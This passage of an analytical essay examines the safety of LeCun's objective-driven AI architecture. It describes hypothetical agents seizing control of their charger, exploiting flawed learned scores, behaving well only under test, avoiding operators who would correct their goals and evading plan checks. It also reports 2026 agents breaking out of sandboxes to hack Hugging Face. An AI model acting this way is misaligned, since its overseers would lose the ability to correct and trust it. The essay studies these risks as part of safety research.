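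It also assumes that the planner's chosen plan has errors like those in the recorded trajectories, but the recordings contain the actions of experts and other controllers, not plans picked by a search. Kim and colleagues state this assumption, and Nath and colleagues need a similar one. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave calibration on the planner's own proposals to future work. A search tends to favour plans whose errors make them look better than they are, so it can weaken even the best available guardrails.

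### What Guaranteed Safe AI adds

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which a system must have a quantitative safety guarantee. This guarantee requires three components. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and ideally society decides this collectively. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

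LeCun's architecture has a world model, and its guardrails partly serve as a specification. But a guardrail need not define how much risk is acceptable, and a low predicted cost is not a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

For the point on a line, the specification could be "never beyond 2", and the world model could bound each real move between 0.9 and 1.1 times the intended one. If every intended move covers half the remaining distance, the real move covers at most 55% of it. At least 45% of the distance is left after each move, so the point never reaches the limit, no matter how many moves it makes. This is a complete proof, which no number of test runs could provide. But it depends on the range of 0.9 to 1.1 being correct. On a surface where real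 moves are 2.5 times the intended size, the first move ends at 2.5, past the limit.

Under the proposal, the safety guarantee can be a proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes exact with more computation. The main argument for it is that tests cannot rule out failures the testers did not find. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges in the 1870s, when about a quarter collapsed within a decade and engineers did not yet have a better theory of them.

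Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that verification works on systems with complete rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, a system could hardly obtain accurate enough data about the real situation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends the proposal, treats these as the two most substantial critiques.

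Proofs have become easier to produce since 2024. AI models can now help write ones millions of lines long that Lean accepts, so this step may no longer be the hardest part. But this does not answer either critic, because a proof checker can only check claims about the world model, not the actual wax or the slippery road. If the world model left out temperature, the wax would still burn even if a verifier proved that the robot never enters a state the model counts as overheated.

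A cautious world model would allow for every temperature compatible with the camera image, so the proof would fail. The engineers would then learn, before using the robot, that it needs an infrared camera. But they would still have to know that temperature matters.

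## Whether built-in costs would give a planner the right motives

A guardrail against overheating wax doesn't prevent a machine from spilling rice. Nobody can list every harmful thing a capable machine might do, so LeCun also wants to build in general drives to guide it where no specific rule applies. These drives are terms of the intrinsic cost, the fixed part of his cost function.

### The drives LeCun proposes

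LeCun's 2022 paper compares the intrinsic cost to pain, pleasure and hunger in animals. The cost would be low when a robot has a full battery, stands upright, affects its surroundings or meets a new situation. It would rise near extreme heat or when the robot holds a dangerous tool. Other terms in the cost would make human company and praise rewarding, human joy pleasant and human pain unpleasant, which LeCun likens to empathy in social animals.

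Some of these drives are meant mainly to help the robot learn. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes curiosity as choosing actions whose outcomes the machine cannot predict reliably, then correcting the world model if the prediction was wrong. Babies do this when they drop toys from a high chair and watch them fall. The social drives are meant to make the robot treat people well. The paper covers them in a few sentences and gives no formula for any.

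LeCun returned to the idea in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that researchers should give AI "maternal instincts". Hinton said a mother controlled by her baby was the only good example he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's proposal was "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", as quoted by midian182 in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails and called such hard-wired objectives the AI equivalent of instincts.

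Hinton and LeCun agree less than this suggests. LeCun's list includes subservience, but Hinton argued that trying to keep machines permanently subservient would not work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Subservience can also conflict with empathy, for example when somebody orders a robot to hurt another person. If the planner minimised a weighted sum of the two costs, whichever weight happened to be larger would decide what the robot did.

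LeCun's post also listed simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Engineers know how to start implementing these rules because a planner can compare the arm's predicted path with the predicted positions of people, but they have no comparable measurement for empathy or submission.

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before they act. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) reports that he admitted this would not be simple but thought engineers could solve it.

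### Why a drive for energy can become a drive for control

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like designs, examined LeCun's proposed drives in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (May 2023). He accepts that the architecture might lead to a kind and controllable AI, but argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost to get that result, and that LeCun's suggestions would probably produce the opposite.

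Byrnes begins with the drives that have nothing to do with people. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, has resources and keeps others from changing its goal. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. He quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

Suppose a robot relies on staff to charge it overnight, and they forget one night in ten. Its cost function assigns 10 to an empty battery, so relying on the staff has an expected cost of 1 per night. The robot could instead take the key to the charging cupboard, which would prevent any further empty batteries but has a one-time cost of 6 for the effort and the staff's displeasure. Over five nights, relying on the staff has an expected cost of only 5, so a planner that looks five nights ahead doesn't take the key. A planner that looks seven nights ahead does,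 because the expected cost of relying on the staff rises to 7.

This cost function has no term for control over the charger. If the one-off penalty were raised to 20, the problem would still arise at horizons longer than 20 nights. A hard constraint against taking the key would prevent this plan, but the planner could still look for another, such as persuading the staff to leave the cupboard open.

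Byrnes applies the same reasoning to pain and curiosity. If people might damage the robot, or might not give it enough new things to explore, it can lower its expected cost by making itself less dependent on them.

The designers could try leaving out all three drives. But curiosity may be essential for training the world model, and useful assignments create the same incentive. For example, an agent that has to design a better solar cell needs to stay on and to have a laboratory. The designers could also treat the robot well, so that it never had reason to worry about its battery. Byrnes replies that this works with most people because they have other motives, including kindness and respect for norms. Somebody without those motives may cooperate only as long as they benefit from it.

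Only a planner that can predict people's behaviour over days and compare very different courses of action would pose this danger. LeWorldModel predicts 25 movements of a simulated block, so it could not find the plan with the key. The argument applies to the much more capable planners that LeCun hopes to build.

### Putting kindness into a formula

Drives that favour control might do little harm if the planner also had stronger drives to care about people. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write drives of this second kind. Writing them must be possible in principle, because some mechanism in the human brain produces kindness, but how that mechanism works is an open question.

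Since LeCun gives no details, Byrnes works out what the social drives might look like in practice. People watch video recorded by the robot and score each frame out of 10 on five questions. Engineers combine the scores into one number, with pain counting against the total, and train a network to predict that number for new frames. They then freeze the network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

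He then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it for the drugs. The table compares his scores for this scene with made-up scores for an ordinary afternoon visit and weights every question equally.

| Question | Drugged people | Ordinary visit |
|---|---|---|
| Am I interacting with humans? | 10 | 8 |
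| Are nearby humans experiencing joy? | 10 | 6 |
| Am I in the company of humans? | 10 | 10 |
| Is a human praising me? | 10 | 2 |
| Is a human in pain? (subtracted) | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** | **24** |

The drugged people get the highest possible score. The score leaves out consent, freedom and health because none of the questions cover them. Adding three more questions would help with this scene, but the designers would have to anticipate every such omission.

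Byrnes thinks that some failure of this general kind is likely and sees no strong reason to expect otherwise, but he does not claim that the AI would certainly act this way. A high score for a scene does not mean that the agent will plan to bring it about, just as Byrnes does not seek out heroin although it would feel good.

Progress in language models since 2023 weakens the example somewhat. A current model given a description of the drugged people would almost certainly rate the scene as terrible, so designers could now build a much better score than one based on five questions. To use it, they would have to translate the planner's latent representations into something the language model could rate, possibly thousands of times per decision. They would still have to deal with Byrnes's next point, which applies to any learned score.

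### Two learned scores and a search for their mistakes

The Prosociality Score Model learns from scenes people have labelled, but it has to score scenes nobody has seen yet. The critic similarly has to estimate future costs in situations the agent has never been in. Fixing one problem would not fix the other, since the critic could still misjudge which plans lead to good scenes even if the model scored every scene correctly.

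Both errors are worse than ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar data because the planner searches for actions with low costs, so it tends to find the cases where a cost is wrongly low. Byrnes gives an example of each error.

In the first, films of happy people happen to give the AI a good score. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures, meaningless to a human viewer, produce an extremely good score. This becomes a problem if somebody wants to turn the films off, because the AI then has a reason to prevent that.

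The second example is an AI that can invent new technology. Its possible plans include changes to the world unlike anything in history, so the critic has no relevant training data for them. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of one strange plan, the search is likely to select that plan. The AI would then rate the plan as an excellent solution, even though people would see it as exploiting an error.

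Making the intrinsic cost immutable also makes these errors permanent, and it can introduce new ones. A reader pointed out that in LeCun's design the intrinsic cost receives the world model's latent representation, not the raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the score generalise somewhat better but would make the training examples much harder for people to label. If someone feels physically well but is in distress, the right label depends on which of the two the representation describes. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its representation can change while the cost network that uses it stays fixed.

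Another reader suggested learning what people feel by predicting large amounts of video. In the practical version that ended the discussion, engineers would train a video predictor, then fit a small classifier to its internal numbers using a modest set of labelled examples. Byrnes agreed that engineers should do this, but regarded it as standard practice that leaves the hard part unsolved.

He sees some promise in a penalty that keeps the AI close to familiar situations. But a strong enough penalty would also stop it from learning new things or doing research.

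Experiments support parts of this argument. Planners pick plans whose costs a model underestimates, and learned safety filters fail on unfamiliar objects. Nobody has tested the larger claim, that a capable agent with LeCun's drives would seek power over people, because no such agent exists.

Byrnes and LeCun also disagree about when researchers need an answer. A vision paper can reasonably leave details for later, but Byrnes compares LeCun's to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that spends only a few sentences on whether the species would care about humans. He would stop the rest of the programme until somebody had solved that problem. If the world model and planner came first, people might know how to build a capable but callous AI before they knew how to build a kind one.

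### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun rejects the idea that more intelligent machines would try to take over. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports his view that the debate about existential risk wrongly equates intelligence with dominance, and that even among humans the smartest are not the ones in charge. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, quotes him as saying that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves. LeCun told Manyika that scientists would direct AI research assistants in the same way and "still be their boss".

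Intelligence alone does not supply a goal. A chess program can beat every human player without any tendency to seek power outside the game, which counters the view that ambition appears by itself once a machine is clever enough.

Byrnes's argument does not depend on a drive to dominate, however. The robot that takes the key has only a drive to keep its battery charged, and it plans seven nights ahead. The comparison with advisers is also weaker than it looks, because advisers share most human motives and depend on the people around them, and a leader can dismiss them. Designers would have to build those motives and that dependence into a machine, and Byrnes asks how they would do it.

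LeCun also argues that AI improves step by step in many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The article reports his statement in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

Gradual progress gives engineers a chance to find faults while their systems are still weak, but it helps less with a fault that appears only when the planner can look far enough ahead. In the charger example, the robot would cooperate in every test with a horizon of five nights or fewer.

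### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, LeCun applied his view to real cases of AI agents breaking into computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed poor human oversight and system design in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he called the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, "leaky and horribly designed". He said such incidents were "totally preventable". In Seoul he gave a similar explanation for recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms.

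Better sandboxes might well have prevented the break-in. But if the agents did what somebody had asked, the incident also illustrates Byrnes's concern, because they used means that the assignment's owners did not want. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach but does not change which plans score best, so it matters more as the agent gets better at escaping.

The incident is weak evidence about LeCun's own design, since it did not involve a planner of the kind he proposes. It gives some support to his case for guardrails, because software can check a rule like "Do not connect to any computer outside this list" before each action, and 金融界 reports his view that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a language model completely. It does not support his case for drives like empathy, because enforcing that rule would not require a measure of human joy.

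### Checking the parts and reading the plans

In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), Ivan Vendrov is more optimistic about the architecture, although he also considers it dangerous by default. He points out that the world model only makes predictions, and that the agent acts because it predicts a particular low-cost state. If researchers can decode the predicted states, they can see what the agent is about to do and reject any plan whose predicted states include a catastrophe.

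Checking the plans could work even if the drives are flawed. A person reading the plan with the charger key would not need to understand why it scored well. Vendrov warns that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn how the checks work and avoid them, but he thinks the separate, relatively transparent parts give the people checking a big advantage.

He does not expect good drives to guarantee good behaviour. Most of the system's intelligence would be in the world model, while its motives would come from fairly simple fixed terms, so its behaviour would emerge from how the parts interact. He compares this to self-driving cars, whose components engineers can understand and debug separately. The cars still need constant testing and backup systems because the components interact with one another and with many kinds of road.

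Safety would then depend heavily on the people who deploy the system, because they decide how much power it has, how far ahead it may plan and how carefully to check its plans. Vendrov suggests a rule of thumb from computer engineering, that each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much. Going from 99% to 99.999% would cost a thousand times as much, which gives every company a reason to stop early. He concludes that this kind of AI would require a lot of coordination between developers.

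Self-driving cars are an easier case for built-in costs, because their designers can describe most of what they want in terms of distances and speeds, and because a car does not choose its route through a test in order to pass it. A planner that predicts its testers' behaviour, however, might behave well during tests because failing them would raise its expected cost later.

Vendrov also doubts that the system's parts would stay separate. If engineers train them all together, the world model or the configurator might start to influence actions directly, as a policy does. The predicted states would then no longer fully explain the system's actions.

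### An altruism controller

A second reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes changes to the design. "H-JEPA" here means LeCun's whole 2022 architecture, not the system that AMI Labs published under that name in 2026. The post argues that a mixture of selfish and social drives might even be useful, since a completely obedient robot would be dangerous if the wrong person controlled it.

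Its main proposal is an "Altruism Controller", which tracks how much the social terms and the other terms each contribute to the cost at each level of planning. Terms such as saving energy should dominate when a robot opens a kitchen cupboard to find a knife, but people's happiness should matter more when it plans a whole day around them. If a plan for the day depended unusually strongly on power or resources, the controller would interrupt and have the system plan again with different settings.

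This would probably catch the robot that takes the key, because the battery term accounts for nearly all of that plan's advantage. It would miss the plan to drug people, which would look exceptionally altruistic because the controller relies on the same social score that the plan exploits.

The post therefore also suggests adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan shows sound reasoning in ethics, psychology, science and other disciplines. It acknowledges that people disagree about these disciplines, that the controller could fail, and that the modified system would not be provably safe. It says the same is true of other practical approaches, including training language models on human feedback. If the robot could tamper with its own parts, even the immutable cost would offer no protection.

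Byrnes answered that he would not know what code to write. To set aside disagreement between people, he assumed that the system had to satisfy only one opinionated person, Alice. Even then, he could not say how to turn her idea of good reasoning into part of a critic.

He still saw the problem as open more than two years later, when he published the post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* in December 2025.

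### What a trained policy might be aiming at

A reactive policy doesn't need a cost to minimise when it runs, but someone still has to choose what to reward or imitate in training. The trained policy has no separate objective to inspect, and it may have learned an unintended objective.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analyse this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it does not search for anything. Training a neural network is a form of optimisation, and the resulting network may itself be an optimiser. If it is, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective.

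"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. The training reward is 1 for reaching a door. An objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red would produce the same behaviour in training, so success there can't show which objective the agent has learned. In a new maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, an agent that had learned to reach doors would go to the door, while one that had learned to reach red things would go just as skilfully to the red object.

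Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people do not generally value that for its own sake, and some choose not to have children. This is a real case, though Hubinger and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

They do not claim that every network is an optimiser, and they say the conditions under which training produces one are very poorly understood. Later work on chess supports the possibility that a trained network can be an optimiser, but does not settle it. Leela's policy network looks ahead, but researchers have not found a separate objective inside it.

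An objective-driven system avoids the ambiguity about doors only if somebody writes the cost by hand. If the cost is a network trained on pictures of red doors, it too may have learned to score redness. Testers can check this by comparing the network's scores for a picture of a blue door and a picture of a red vase, whereas with a policy they have to put the agent in a suitable maze and infer its objective from what it does.

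LeCun's system could also contain hidden optimisers, since its world model and critic are large trained networks. One of Vendrov's readers argued that there is little reason for training to produce a second optimiser inside a system that already plans. Another replied that each module might do its own job better by optimising something. Byrnes considers this danger unlikely. His main concern is that every part could work as its label describes and the plan could still be harmful.

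Millidge argues that a planner is more likely than a trained policy to do something entirely new, which is a reason to prefer policies. The plan with the charger key is a good example, because a planner could produce it even if no recording showed a robot taking a key.

This advantage shrinks when a policy learns by trial and error, as many of the most capable language models now do, because training rewards any method that works, including those no person has demonstrated.

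*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen et al., Science, 2024) defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. If people control such an agent's reward and might withhold it, a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to remove their control over it.

They also argue that tests are unlikely to reveal this in time. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until it ends, while a test realistic enough to fool the agent might give it a real chance to escape control. They therefore propose that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and control the resources needed to build them.

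If the system LeCun hopes to build becomes capable enough, their definition covers it, but not a robot arm that plans a few seconds ahead. The definition can also cover a policy that reinforcement learning has trained to pursue distant rewards. Their argument depends more on the agent's horizon and ability than on whether it compares plans at inference time. People cannot simply withhold LeCun's intrinsic cost as they could a reward they hand out. But a planner with a drive for human praise or a full battery still depends on people, so part of the incentive remains.

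### Inspection, correction and trust

The planner is easier to inspect than a reactive policy. Singh could trace LeWorldModel's failures on distant goals to the cost by replacing only the cost. Researchers have also learned a good deal about policies from their internal numbers, but they first have to find out which numbers matter. But if the planner's representation leaves out a danger, a plan that leads straight to it can look safe to anyone who reads it, as Mootz and colleagues demonstrated with the block in the maze.

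A planner is also easier to correct than a policy while its horizon is short, because a change to the cost takes effect at once, whereas a policy needs further training that may alter its behaviour elsewhere. The design in LeCun's 2022 paper loses part of this advantage because the intrinsic cost must be protected from external modification as well as from learning. This makes tampering harder but prevents the owners from repairing a drive that turns out to be wrong. They could still adjust its weight if they controlled the configurator.

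A more capable planner might also act to prevent the correction. Suppose a robot's cost is the squared distance from a goal at 3, and it predicts that its operators will move the goal to 5. The robot would then go to 5, which has a cost of 4 under its present cost function. If avoiding the operators has a cost of only 1, the planner will avoid them. Today's planners cannot make this calculation, because their world models do not predict how operators will change their costs. A reactive policy does not make it either, unless it has learned something equivalent in training.

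Whether to trust a system in new situations depends on what has changed and what the cost measures. If a robot's task has measurable limits on force, speed or position, a planner with well-calibrated guardrails deserves more trust in a new room than a policy that has only behaved well in the old one, as JEPA-Shield's parking tests suggest.

Those tests give no reason to trust a planner that uses a learned score for kindness. If the score were wrong, the planner's ability to cope with new surroundings would make the error more harmful. A policy that has learned to follow red things may get lost in an unfamiliar maze, but a good planner with the same mistaken goal would find the red vase. Neither built-in drives nor a good record in training is yet a sound reason to trust an agent with broad abilities and a long horizon.
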